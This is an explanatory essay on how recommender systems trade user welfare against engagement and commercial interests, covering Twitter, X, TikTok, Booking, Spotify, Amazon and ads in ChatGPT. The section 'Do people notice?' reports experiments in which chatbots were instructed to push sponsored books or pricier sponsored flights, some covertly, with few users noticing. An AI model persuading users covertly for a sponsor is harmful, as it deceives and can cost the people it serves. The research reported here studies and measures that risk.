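Engagement more than doubles before she has any reason to quit. It peaks at 22.5, where she gains nothing from the app, and then drops to zero because she stops opening it. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this always happens when only moreishness varies. Because she can leave, the feed can't make her worse off than she would be without it, but it can still remove all of its benefit to her. The model would also explain why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

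Real people may be less well protected than the model's user, who foresees everything. Someone who remembers the ten good videos and forgets the other twenty will keep opening Feed A. In the digital addiction experiment, people used their apps less once they could set limits, which suggests that many people don't fully control their use.

A person could try to retrain the feed instead of leaving. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) gives the example of someone who wants calm music while she works. Suppose that lively tracks keep her listening for 30 minutes and calm ones for 20. She would have to resist lively music more than a third of the time before the platform got more listening time from calm music and so had reason to recommend it.

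### When more use does mean more welfare

Engagement is a good guide to welfare in this model if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such content to salad, since a host can safely keep refilling a salad bowl.

If items differ in value, engagement can be a misleading measure of how well they serve people, even when no one is acting on impulse. Someone with a dripping tap may need only one three-minute video. A ten-part series that solves the same problem would keep her watching longer but serve her worse, even though she deliberately watches every part.

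Removing all moreish content would also be a mistake, because such content is often enjoyable. If *v* in the example rose by 0.032 for every 0.1 increase in *p*, welfare would be highest at *p* = 0.5, where it would be 10.8 instead of 10.

A company could look for signs of which kind of content it has. It could ask people how they felt about a visit and check whether satisfaction falls once visits pass a certain length. It could suggest a break, which should make little difference to people who still want to watch but help others stop if they are only being pulled along. Or it could track how many people open the app as well as how long they stay. If fewer people come but each stays longer, moreishness is a likely cause.

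The model shows how engagement and welfare can come apart, but it contains no data on how often they do. It also always sides with the reflective self. Someone may believe that she ought to watch documentaries and yet be perfectly content with sitcoms, and it isn't obvious that the belief is a better guide to her welfare than the contentment. (A second-order desire, such as wanting not to want sitcoms, raises the same difficulty.)

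### What Twitter's ranking amplified

Asking people about each post is the most direct way to find out whether they want what a feed gives them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). A browser extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all of these posts in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter.

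The posts that Twitter's ranking chose expressed more anger than the newest posts, by 0.47 standard deviations. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 in each case. Readers felt angrier after reading them, by 0.27, but also slightly happier, by 0.12. They felt worse about the other side, by 0.17. A 2023 version of the paper gives percentages for the political posts:

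| Share of political posts | Twitter's ranking | Newest first |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed anger | 62% | 52% |
| Expressed hostility to the author's opponents | 46% | 38% |
| Came from the reader's own side | 50% | 48% |
| Came from the other side | 16% | 11% |

The last two rows don't fit the filter bubble claim, because the ranking increased posts from the other side more than posts from the reader's own side.

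People wanted the posts that the ranking chose slightly more than the newest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted its political posts less, by 0.18. The overall result gives the defence of engagement some support, although the difference in ratings is tiny compared with the difference in use. A company that judged by the extra use would greatly overestimate how much better people liked the feed. The ratings don't settle whether people were better off overall. If they mildly enjoyed many more posts, the total benefit could be large. But Milli and colleagues asked only about the first ten posts, and if the later ones were like the last twenty in Feed A, the total could be negative.

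They then built a third feed for each person from the posts she had said she wanted. They scored each answer 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no, and kept the ten highest-scoring posts. This feed was less angry, sad, anxious and partisan than Twitter's, and it made readers happier.

One drawback was that it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer posts from the other side, and less hostile mainly because it left out attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. In a further analysis, choosing the less hostile posts when several had the same score largely solved the problem.

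A real platform would probably gain less from ranking by stated preferences, because it would have to predict people's answers for millions of posts, whereas the researchers already had them. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically correlated with people's actual answers at only about 0.2. But the researchers had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, and Twitter had picked half of them for engagement. With a larger selection, people might have chosen civil posts from the other side. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

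How a platform asks users what they want may also matter. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48 per cent of participants preferred a feed built from an interview about what they wanted, and 29 per cent preferred a baseline feed. Only slightly more participants preferred a feed built with a more structured manual method (33 per cent) than preferred the baseline (28 per cent).

### Replying to what you dislike

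Research on X in the autumn of 2024 suggests that replies are part of the reason a system trained on people's own behaviour chooses posts they don't want. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, measured how important 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, were to 715 American users. A language model labelled the values expressed in posts from the accounts these users followed, and the researchers checked which of those posts X promoted into the For You feed.

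People's values correlated at 0.30 with the values common in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values that X's algorithm amplified. The negative correlation was stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a replication, the correlation was again clearly negative for Democrats but slightly positive for Republicans.

People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values. Their replies had almost no correlation with their values (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), perhaps because people often reply in order to argue. X's ranking gives replies far more weight than likes, so if a Democrat keeps arguing with posts she objects to, the system will show her more of them. The simulation of X's 2023 ranking relied on the view that a reply is a sign of thought, which these results also give reason to doubt.

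Epstein and colleagues say that this explanation still needs a causal test. Their data on what people engaged with came from only 149 participants, and replies made up 6.8 per cent of the 961 actions. A mismatch is also not always a failure, since someone who cares about the environment may want to know what opponents of environmental protection are saying.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) found a similar gap among Americans aged 18 to 24. Of 38 people who used social media for news and passed the initial checks, 34 said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with low-quality posts in a mock feed. The 20 who completed usable interviews tended to blame the ranking algorithm. This excused their own behavior, but they did choose better sources when the researchers asked them to put together a feed for an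 invented person.

### Products people use but wish did not exist

Someone can also have good reason to use a product that makes her worse off. If all her friends organise their social lives on an app, leaving it would cut her off from them, even if everybody would be happier without it.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this idea with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked how much money each student would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The researchers would later pick a price at random, and a student would get the offer only if her answer implied that she would accept it, so she had no reason to exaggerate. They also asked what students would pay, or need to be paid, for all participating students at their university to deactivate the app together. *Product market traps in social media*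 (2026), a policy brief by the same researchers, gives the averages:

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment a user needs to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment a user needs to leave when others are also being asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| What a user would pay for everyone to leave, herself included | $24 | $6 |
| The same, averaged over users and non-users | $43 | $9 |

On a dollar scale where life without TikTok on campus is 0, the average user is at −$24 when everyone, including her, uses it. If she alone quit, she would fall to −$79, so she stays. A standard measure of consumer surplus would count that $55 difference as TikTok's value to her, because the measure takes everyone else's use as given.

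A feed can hold a user's attention without serving her even if she understands her situation perfectly and has excellent self-control. Among users who wished the app didn't exist, 40 per cent on TikTok and 76 per cent on Instagram said they stayed mainly for fear of missing out.

It is clearer that the trap exists than how large it is. When money was involved, 60 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users put a negative value on having the app on campus. When the researchers simply asked whether they would prefer a world without the app, 33 per cent of TikTok users and 57 per cent of Instagram users said yes, so the two methods rank the apps in opposite order. For comparison, only 5 per cent of all participants wanted a world without Maps.

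The World Happiness Report (2026) concludes from this research that many users would be better off if social media platforms did not exist. That conclusion goes somewhat beyond what a four-week experiment can show on a campus, where students can easily meet in person. The experiment also tested whole platforms rather than their recommender systems. Ranking may add to the pressure by promoting whatever everyone is talking about, but even a feed that suited each user perfectly could leave them all in the trap.

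### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its ranking would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially conversations between friends and family, over passive watching. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, expected people to spend less time on the site but get more out of that time.

Leaked documents cited by Cunningham and colleagues contain some of the company's own tests of the ranking change. The number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5 per cent compared with a group that didn't get the change. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between people with the new ranking and a group that had kept the old one for six months.

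These results don't prove that the change failed. Ranking experiments rarely move broad measures such as well-being by more than 0.05 standard deviations, and when only one person's feed changes, her friends behave much as before. But the change had a weakness that the two-selves model would predict, because Facebook had replaced some measures of behaviour with others, and angry arguments produce many comments. In 2021, after the complaints from political parties, the company stopped ranking political posts higher because they were predicted to get comments and shares.

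### Surveys, quality signals and retention

Platforms reply that no company runs the system their critics attack. Companies use surveys and estimates of quality as well as clicks, and many judge a change to the system by user retention.

YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. After three weeks, people were watching 0.5 per cent less, but after three months they were watching more than a comparison group. Facebook removed many of the quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, those users were slightly more active, with about 0.4 per cent more views of posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. A short test would have favoured the worse content in both cases, but the longer-term results are good evidence that people eventually turn away from some kinds of junk, as defenders of engagement predict.

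Retention is still a measure of behaviour. It can help detect clickbait, which annoys people until they leave, but not a habit that a person regrets, because habits bring people back. It also can't detect a collective trap, because people in one have good reason to stay. In the two-selves model, people keep coming back as long as they gain anything at all.

Companies still sometimes treat use as evidence of quality. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports tests of a new system at Pinterest. It treats more "successful sessions" and more total time spent as support for the claim that the system improves "user engagement quality", but Feed A would also do well on time spent.

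Surveys come closer to what people think. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using predicted answers to questions such as "Is this post worth your time?". When Facebook added this prediction to its ranking of political posts in a 15-day test, views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent. In another test, Facebook used predictions of which posts people would dismiss. "Worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3 per cent, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10 per cent.

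Survey answers depend heavily on the question. "Worth your time" is a low bar, and workshop participants said it was hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. Several platforms reported that ranking by survey predictions could also help retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this. Many of them worked for platforms, and much of their evidence comes from company tests that outsiders can't repeat. They also note that most platforms find it hard to detect any effect of ranking changes on overall satisfaction, so it is unclear how much the surveys have helped users.

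Averages can hide harm to a minority. A diet video may be fine for most viewers but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. In *Algorithms and Parasitic Content on Social Media*, Solheim and Wang (2026) report that, in an earlier field experiment, algorithms suggested more weight-loss content to users who showed an interest in body positivity, a movement that encourages people to accept their bodies as they are. They registered a laboratory experiment to measure how this affects people's welfare. A system that groups weight loss and body positivity under "bodies" could make this mistake with little change in its average satisfaction score.

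### Harm to people other than the user

Suppose a false rumour about a schoolteacher entertains 10,000 readers, and most of them say it was worth their time. A feed that measured more accurately what readers want would rank the rumour higher. The rumour harms the teacher, who may never see the post or get a survey about it.

The same problem affects hostile political posts. In the Twitter audit, ranking by stated preferences left attacks on the other side about as common as before, because many readers apparently wanted them. A feed can also shift its users' political opinions, as happened when Gauthier and colleagues switched on X's algorithm. Those opinions can influence elections, which affect people who have never used X.

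A large experiment found that benefits to society and to users can conflict. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 US election. The 9,386 participants installed a browser extension that changed what they saw on desktop computers. For example, some rankings promoted constructive posts, and another added news from reliable sources.

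On average, the new rankings reduced hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations, including a 1.5-degree drop in the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other. They also slightly worsened people's reported experiences on social media, by 0.038 standard deviations. The effect on hostility is weak evidence on its own, because the researchers tested ten outcomes and many participants skipped the later surveys. But it is similar to what Piccardi and colleagues found when they moved hostile posts down on X.

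The conflict can be avoided. One of the five rankings, which promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, reduced hostility by 0.042 standard deviations without detectably worsening people's experience. Adding news reduced hostility about as much but worsened people's experience by 0.068 standard deviations. Across all five rankings, daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit but rose by 19 seconds on X. X's own ranking was therefore not maximising the time these people spent there.

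Removing toxic posts may even harm the people who no longer see them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, followed 664 users of the same three platforms for six weeks. An extension hid toxic posts and comments from a randomly chosen group. This group's symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar number of random posts had no such effect.

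People in the group also became lonelier. The researchers suggest that the extension hid what friends and political allies were saying along with the abuse. The adverse effect was larger for people who saw more posts from ordinary users rather than big accounts. The sample is small for such a surprising result, so the study needs repeating. If the result holds, readers' mental health, considered alone, would be a reason to leave toxic posts up. The researchers don't recommend this, because other studies have linked online hate speech to violence against minorities.

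A platform can ask users to think about others. Facebook has asked people whether posts were "good for the world", and documents cited by Cunningham and colleagues show that users judged posts with very high reach good less often than average and bad more often. This question is better at capturing harm to others than "Do you want to see more like this?" But users can only consider harm they know about, and someone who believes the rumour about the teacher may think spreading it protects children.

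## Whose interests besides the user's does the ranking serve?

A travel site that ranks hotels for a visitor earns money from the hotel she books, and it may earn more from some hotels than from others. Hotel owners all want their hotels to appear near the top, whether or not those hotels suit her.

Companies that sell advertising have a commercial interest in engagement. But companies also have reasons to rank one item above another that would hold the user's attention equally well. A shop makes a bigger margin on some products, and at the end of winter it wants to clear its unsold coats. A marketplace takes a commission on each sale, and sellers may pay the marketplace for a better position. Many platforms sell their own goods or make their own shows, and keep more of the money when people choose those.

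### Ranking by commission

Suppose a booking site scores each hotel with this formula:

Score = (1 − λ)·relevance + λ·commission

Relevance is the site's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how well the hotel suits this visitor. Commission is the share of the room price that the hotel pays the site. The company chooses λ (lambda), the weight on its own income. Hotel X has a relevance of 0.80 and pays 10 per cent, while hotel Y has a relevance of 0.74 and pays 25 per cent.

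| λ | Score of hotel X | Score of hotel Y | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.740 | X |
| 0.2 | 0.660 | 0.642 | X |
| 0.4 | 0.520 | 0.544 | Y |

The order switches when λ is about 0.29. The visitor sees only the order, so she can't tell whether Y came first because it suits her or because it pays more. Since Y is nearly as good a match, she may be quite happy with it, and then a satisfaction survey wouldn't detect the switch.

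The formula limits how much less relevant a promoted hotel can be and still rank first. At λ = 0.4, Y's extra 15 points of commission make up for a shortfall of 0.10 in relevance, so Y would come first with any relevance above 0.70. At λ = 0.2, they make up for less than 0.04.

Hotels can respond by paying more commission. At λ = 0.4, X regains first place if it raises its commission to just over 16 per cent. Y can then raise its own, and the hotels may end up in their original order with both paying more. If they recover the cost through higher room prices, visitors also pay more.

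The booking sites Expedia and Booking.com let hotels pay a higher commission in return for more visibility. In 2019, six booking sites promised the British competition authority that they would tell customers when commission affected the ranking.

### Multi-stakeholder recommendation

Researchers would call the booking site's system a multi-stakeholder recommender. *Beyond Personalization* (2019) defines this as a system whose ranking represents the interests of several parties, and so can't be explained purely as a prediction of what users will like. According to the survey *Multistakeholder Recommendation*, academic research concentrated on users, while companies had long considered other parties as well.

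*Patterns of Multistakeholder Recommendation* (Burke and Abdollahpouri, 2017) divides the parties into consumers, providers (who supply the items) and the platform. The party that receives the recommendations may not pay for them. On the restaurant site OpenTable, for example, diners book for free and restaurants pay for each reservation.

In *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, a companion to their 2020 paper, Milano, Taddeo and Floridi (2021) add society as a fourth party. If an app keeps recommending the same walking route, for example, the crowds may damage a wildlife reserve. The parties can overlap. On a dating site, the users are also the providers, since each is a possible match for someone else. The site's interest can conflict with theirs, because people who find a perfect match may close their accounts.

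Milano and colleagues find that designers of such systems weigh these interests using the methods of welfare economics. The designers measure each party's utility, meaning how well an outcome satisfies its preferences, and look for recommendations that do well on all the measures combined. Milano and colleagues adopt this approach for the sake of analysis, without endorsing it, and describe several difficulties.

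The measures have no common unit. Setting λ at 0.4 treats 15 points of commission as worth 0.10 of relevance, but the company can't tell from those numbers whether the exchange is fair. One person can also belong to several groups. Someone who buys a cheap single-use plastic product gets what she wants as a shopper, but as a member of society she may want less plastic waste. The designer has to decide where to stop listing the people affected. And if the recommender helped create the preferences it satisfies, satisfying them is weak evidence that it serves anyone's interests.

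Milano and colleagues reply that most of these difficulties also affect a recommender designed around users alone. Comparing different parties' utilities is an extra problem, but they argue that the user-centred approach only appears to avoid it, because other interests still get into the ranking as adjustments that designers call biases.

Milano and colleagues give the example of an online shop that recommends obscure products more often than its model of the customer would justify, because a large part of its catalogue hardly sells. The shop makes this adjustment on purpose, and selling more of the catalogue may be a legitimate aim. If the customer's preferences are the only standard, however, the adjustment is a bias, which suggests an error that should be removed. Milano and colleagues would write the aim into the system's objective, so that people can discuss how much relevance to give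 up for it.

In the hotel example, the booking site could replace λ with a "bias" of 0.07 added to Y's relevance score and call it an adjustment for "partner quality". Y would come first, as it does at λ = 0.4, but no number in the formula would show how much weight the site gives its own income relative to the visitor's needs.

Writing the aim down lets the company's engineers see the trade-off, but the visitor still sees only a list of hotels. Calling the site a stakeholder also doesn't justify giving its income any particular weight. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025) recommends that each group help decide how to evaluate the recommendations. But under its proposal, the platform would help identify which providers matter most, even though it has its own interests at stake.

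The companion paper also deliberately considers only consequences, not rights. It therefore leaves out the obvious complaint that a site labeling its list "best matches for you" misleads the visitor about how it chose the list, even if she loses only 0.06 of relevance and enjoys her stay.

### Spotify and Amazon

Recommendations on Spotify affect how much musicians earn. As Milano and colleagues describe it, Spotify pools subscription money and divides it among artists in proportion to their streams, counting a play as a stream after 30 seconds. Suppose there are only two subscribers, who pay the same fee. One plays 90 tracks by a pop star and the other plays 10 by a folk singer. The folk singer gets a tenth of the pool, although her only listener paid half of it. Any stream that a recommendation adds for one artist reduces every other artist's share.

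In 2020, Spotify announced a test of Discovery Mode, which lets artists and labels pay to influence recommendations. They choose songs to promote, and the system becomes more likely to pick these for features such as Radio and Autoplay, which choose the next song. Spotify charges nothing in advance but keeps 30 per cent of the recording royalties from the resulting streams. A song therefore needs about 43 per cent more streams in those features to earn as much as before (1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43).

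Spotify said it would recommend only music it thought people would want to hear, and would quickly pull back songs that performed badly. This limits the harm to listeners, much as a low λ does in the hotel example, but it does less for musicians. If every artist joined the programme, no song would have an advantage, and every artist would earn 30 per cent less from those streams. Two members of the US Congress wrote to Spotify in 2021 about the danger of such a race to the bottom. Even an artist who wishes the programme did not exist may have good reason to join, like the students who stay on TikTok because everyone else does.

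Amazon runs a marketplace in which it also competes as a seller. In 2020, the European Commission began investigating how Amazon chose which offer to place in the "Buy Box" beside the main purchase button. In 2022, it took the preliminary view that Amazon's criteria unduly favoured its own retail business and sellers who used its delivery services. Amazon disagreed, but it promised to treat all sellers equally when choosing the offer and to display a second offer if it differed enough from the first in price or delivery. The Commission closed the case without deciding whether Amazon had broken the law.

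Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin and Alexander MacKay studied Amazon's search results in 2023, using a browser extension that recorded what shoppers saw. Amazon's own brands ranked higher than other products with similar observable features. Their advantage was 30 to 60 per cent as large as that of sponsored products. This is evidence that Amazon favours its own brands, but not proof, because Amazon may know things about the products that the researchers could not observe, such as how often customers return them.

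A company can also favour profitable items without a term for profit in its formula. According to a 2019 report in the *Wall Street Journal*, Amazon's lawyers rejected a proposal to add profit to the search ranking. Engineers then added variables that tended to rise with profit, and tested whether the new ranking raised it. Amazon denied that it had changed its criteria to include profitability. If the report is right, outsiders could read the whole formula and find no term for profit, because the company pursued profit through the metric it used to choose between versions.

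### Advertising in AI assistants

AI assistants also recommend hotels and products, and some now carry advertising. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the advertising service by 21 October, and it was available to advertisers in 89 countries. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by then, though many did not see advertisements.

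The advertisements are labeled and appear below ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the rules for the original test, which covered adults on the free and cheapest paid plans. Free users could turn off advertisements if they accepted fewer daily messages. The company promises that advertisements do not influence the answers. In the hotel example, this would mean that λ is zero in the answer and payment affects only what appears underneath.

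In February, OpenAI wrote that if several advertisers matched a conversation, it would show the most relevant one first. A later OpenAI help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, describes a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". In the usual version of such an auction, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score. If one advertiser bids $5 a click with a relevance of 0.4 and another bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8, their scores are 2.0 and 2.4. The second advertiser wins and pays $2.50 a click, just enough to match the first advertiser's score. So a more relevant ad can beat a higher bid, but if two ads are equally relevant, the higher bid wins.

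EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that OpenAI uses separate models and code to select advertisements and to write answers. Such a separation makes advertisements less likely to influence answers by accident, but users have to trust the company's account of it, as they do when X publishes its ranking code.

OpenAI is also testing "Sponsored Agents", chatbots that a business pays for and that people can talk to after clicking on its advertisement. OpenAI introduced them in September in *Reimagining advertising with AI*.

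Google shows ads in AI Mode, the conversational part of its search engine. Sood (2026), in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*, reports that in late October Google extended these ads to ten more countries and, in the United States, to follow-up questions. Google promised to label them clearly. Two weeks later, Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows*, described a single answer with four sponsored placements.

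Other companies have decided against advertising. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click*, the AI search company Perplexity tried sponsored follow-up questions, then gave up advertising over concerns about users' trust. Anthropic promotes its assistant Claude as ad-free.

### Do people notice?

An assistant could recommend a sponsored product itself, not just display an advertisement below its answer. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how well this would work on 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books.

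Each participant chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had favoured. The table's last column gives the average share of the books they named that were sponsored, counting zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

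| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

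A higher position had little effect by itself. The result for the search page could be due to chance, and the neutral chatbot did not do significantly better than the search page. Position probably matters more where people don't compare options, such as when Spotify's Autoplay chooses the next song.

Persuasion had a large effect, but only 22 per cent of people in the basic persuasion group reported any bias. The chatbots praised sponsored books and also discouraged people from choosing the others, by adding caveats or describing them flatly. Conversations with more discouragement were more likely to end in a sponsored choice. The researchers didn't vary these tactics separately, so they can't be sure the tactics caused the difference.

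The labelled group made sponsored choices 5.7 percentage points less often, but this difference could be due to chance. The experiment was too small to show that labels are useless, since the data are also consistent with a true reduction of about 12 points. The low accuracy in the labelled group is also hard to interpret, because someone who saw a label and considered it an honest disclosure might reasonably answer that she had noticed no bias.

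It is less clear that the persuaded people were worse off. Participants could keep their book or take one dollar instead. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. After they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups and hardly changed in the search group. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. However, most people in every group preferred the dollar, so the test could easily miss a difference in how well the books suited them. The books were also free, so nobody could lose money by following the chatbot's advice.

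A more expensive recommendation is a clearer harm. Wu and colleagues tested 23 models with instructions that gently favoured a sponsored flight, and most recommended it even though it cost about twice as much as the alternative. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) builds on that test by looking for ways users could protect themselves. The best was a request of about thirty tokens (roughly twenty words), which reduced sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. This is encouraging, but the user has to suspect a problem before she thinks of making the request.

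Ordinary quality checks might not reveal the problem either. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), instructing models to include advertisements in their answers lowered their scores on some standard tests by only about 2 per cent.

These experiments show what assistants can do when given such instructions, not what ChatGPT or Google's AI Mode does now. OpenAI's rules forbid this behaviour in ChatGPT's own answers. A Sponsored Agent is closer to the labelled chatbot in the book experiment, although a person who clicks on an advertisement has knowingly chosen to talk to a seller.

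### The case for commercial ranking

Running these services costs money, and charging every user would exclude people who can't or won't pay. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's advertising had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by August, and says that advertising helps keep a free version available. A booking site that earned no commission would have to charge travellers or close, and travellers would lose a useful way to compare hotels. It can be reasonable to accept a slightly worse ranking in exchange for a free service.

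Users can also benefit when a ranking takes providers' interests into account. A new hotel with no reviews will rarely come first in a ranking based on past bookings, however good it is. Burke and Abdollahpouri note that a platform may therefore prefer a mix of new and established sellers. *Recommender Systems* (2023) describes a hotel platform that tries to recommend every hotel from time to time so that hotels stay on the platform. According to *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation* (2017), an employer may leave a job site that never recommends its vacancies or fails to find it acceptable candidates, and job seekers would then have fewer openings. In each case the current user may get a slightly worse list, but later users have more to choose from.

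A high bid may even be a sign of quality, because a restaurant that expects its guests to come back can afford to pay more for a first visit. Bids are a poor sign of quality where people buy only once or can't judge what they bought. A hotel beside an airport may be able to pay a 25 per cent commission because it overcharges travellers who will never return.

These arguments support letting sellers pay, but they support hiding the payment much less. A booking site could rank hotels by relevance alone and sell a labelled place above the list. It would probably earn less than from a hidden λ, since some visitors would skip the labelled hotel, but the rest of the list would still show them which hotels suited them best. A subscription doesn't guarantee such a list either, since Spotify's paying subscribers also hear Discovery Mode songs.

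## When does shaping preferences violate autonomy?

A traveller may feel wronged when she learns that a hidden commission put her hotel at the top of the list, even if she enjoyed her stay. She thinks she had a right to choose without somebody secretly manipulating the list.

The 2020 paper by Milano and colleagues leaves room for complaints of this kind. It reviews the literature on the ethics of recommender systems and sorts the problems by two distinctions. A recommender can reduce a person's utility or violate her rights, and it can do so immediately or expose her to the risk of it happening later. These are some of the problems they place:

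| | Immediate harm | Exposure to risk |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | Inappropriate content | Opaque recommendations |
| Rights | Unfair recommendations, encroachment on autonomy and identity | Breaches of privacy |

In this scheme, rights limit what one may do to people, whatever the effect on utility. A better film tomorrow can make up for an unsuitable one that a feed shows a user today, but if the feed violates her autonomy, she has grounds for complaint even if she likes the result and nothing bad follows.

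Milano and colleagues name three ways recommenders can encroach on autonomy: by nudging users in a particular direction, by trying to "addict" them to some kinds of content, and by limiting the options they see. They consider filtering out irrelevant options benign because it can help people decide. They consider persuasion and nudging questionable, and manipulation and coercion possibly malign.

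Hiding 999 of 1,000 hotels helps the user if those 999 are in the wrong city, but limiting options is also on the list of threats to autonomy. Distinguishing helpful filtering from a violation requires a definition of autonomy, which the paper does not give. It is a literature review, and only one of the computer science papers it covers dealt with autonomy, compared with five on fairness. Milano and colleagues explain that purely technical methods have trouble with autonomy because its definitions are qualitative and contested.

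Roughly, people are autonomous when they govern their lives by desires and reasons they can recognise as their own. Philosophers disagree about what makes a desire someone's own, and their theories can imply opposite conclusions about whether the same feed violates autonomy.

### Categories that people don't recognise

Part of the charge concerns personal identity, meaning a person's experience of who she is. Milano and colleagues draw on *Identity, profiling algorithms and a world of ambient intelligence* (de Vries, 2010) and on the idea that people experience themselves partly through the categories others assign them to. They see two ways a recommender could disturb this experience. First, its model of a user keeps changing as other users behave differently, so it helps build her identity as well as recording it. Second, its categories may mean nothing to her. Someone can recognise herself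 as a dog owner, and be proud of it or deny it, but hardly anybody thinks of herself as a buyer of novelty sweaters, even if that category predicts her clicks better.

De Vries makes the original argument more cautiously, using the philosopher Paul Ricoeur's distinction between *what* I am and *who* I am. What I am includes the ways I resemble other people or my past self, such as being French or having a certain character. Who I am depends on which of these I take on as my own. Ricoeur's model for this is a promise, which I intend to keep even if I change. On this view, people have access to themselves only through categories that language, family, law and technology supply, so an algorithm does no harm merely by supplying more. De Vries also says that nobody can predict the specific effects without knowing the details of the technology.

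Ricoeur's distinction suggests what might be wrong with a hidden category. A woman whom others call a Catholic can embrace the description, leave the Church or argue about what being a Catholic involves. She can't respond in these ways to a statistical cluster she has never heard of. But the cluster can change how she sees herself only through the feed it produces.

Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, describe how someone who is repeatedly recommended one genre of music may come to think of herself as a fan of it, even if it had never mattered much to her. This is plausible, but people also become fans of a genre because an older brother owned the records, so the change in identity alone doesn't show that her autonomy has suffered.

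### Recommenders as traps

The anthropologist Nick Seaver spent parts of 2011 to 2016 among developers of music recommenders in the United States. *Captivating algorithms* (Seaver, 2018) reports that many of them described their work as "hooking" people. The chief scientist of a personalised radio service explained that new listeners get the biggest hits because the system has no information about them yet. "I'm just trying to get you hooked," he said. He also said his job was to make sure the music was awesome, and saw no conflict between the two aims.

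Seaver connects this way of talking to a change in how companies measured success. Researchers used to judge a recommender mainly by its root mean square error, which measures how far its predicted ratings were from the ratings people gave. In 2009 Netflix awarded a million dollars to a team that had cut this error by 10 per cent, but it never used the winning algorithm. By then it was moving from sending DVDs by post to streaming, and it wanted subscribers to keep watching. Studies also found that, past a certain point, more accurate predictions did not make users more satisfied. Developers turned to what Seaver calls captivation metrics, such as how long people stay and whether they return, and treated staying as a sign of satisfaction.

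Seaver uses the anthropology of animal traps to understand such systems. Otis Mason, a curator at the Smithsonian, wrote in 1900 that a trap reflects careful study of the animal's habits, likes and weaknesses. The trap works only if the animal walks in. Seaver argues that most technology designed to change behaviour similarly falls between persuasion and coercion, so asking whether users are free or forced is of little use. Milano and colleagues agree that a trap exploits its target's agency without removing it.

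The comparison to traps explains how a system can steer people through their own choices, but not which systems violate autonomy. Seaver follows the anthropologist Alfred Gell in counting works of art as traps too, and suggests that nobody lives free of all traps. If an absorbing novel is a trap, some traps are welcome. The interviews are evidence of what developers intended, not of how far they succeeded. Seaver recommends turning traps to new ends, and Milano and colleagues ask how users could make the traps work for them. Both suggestions require a way to tell which ends are a user's own.

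### From cooking videos to extreme dieting

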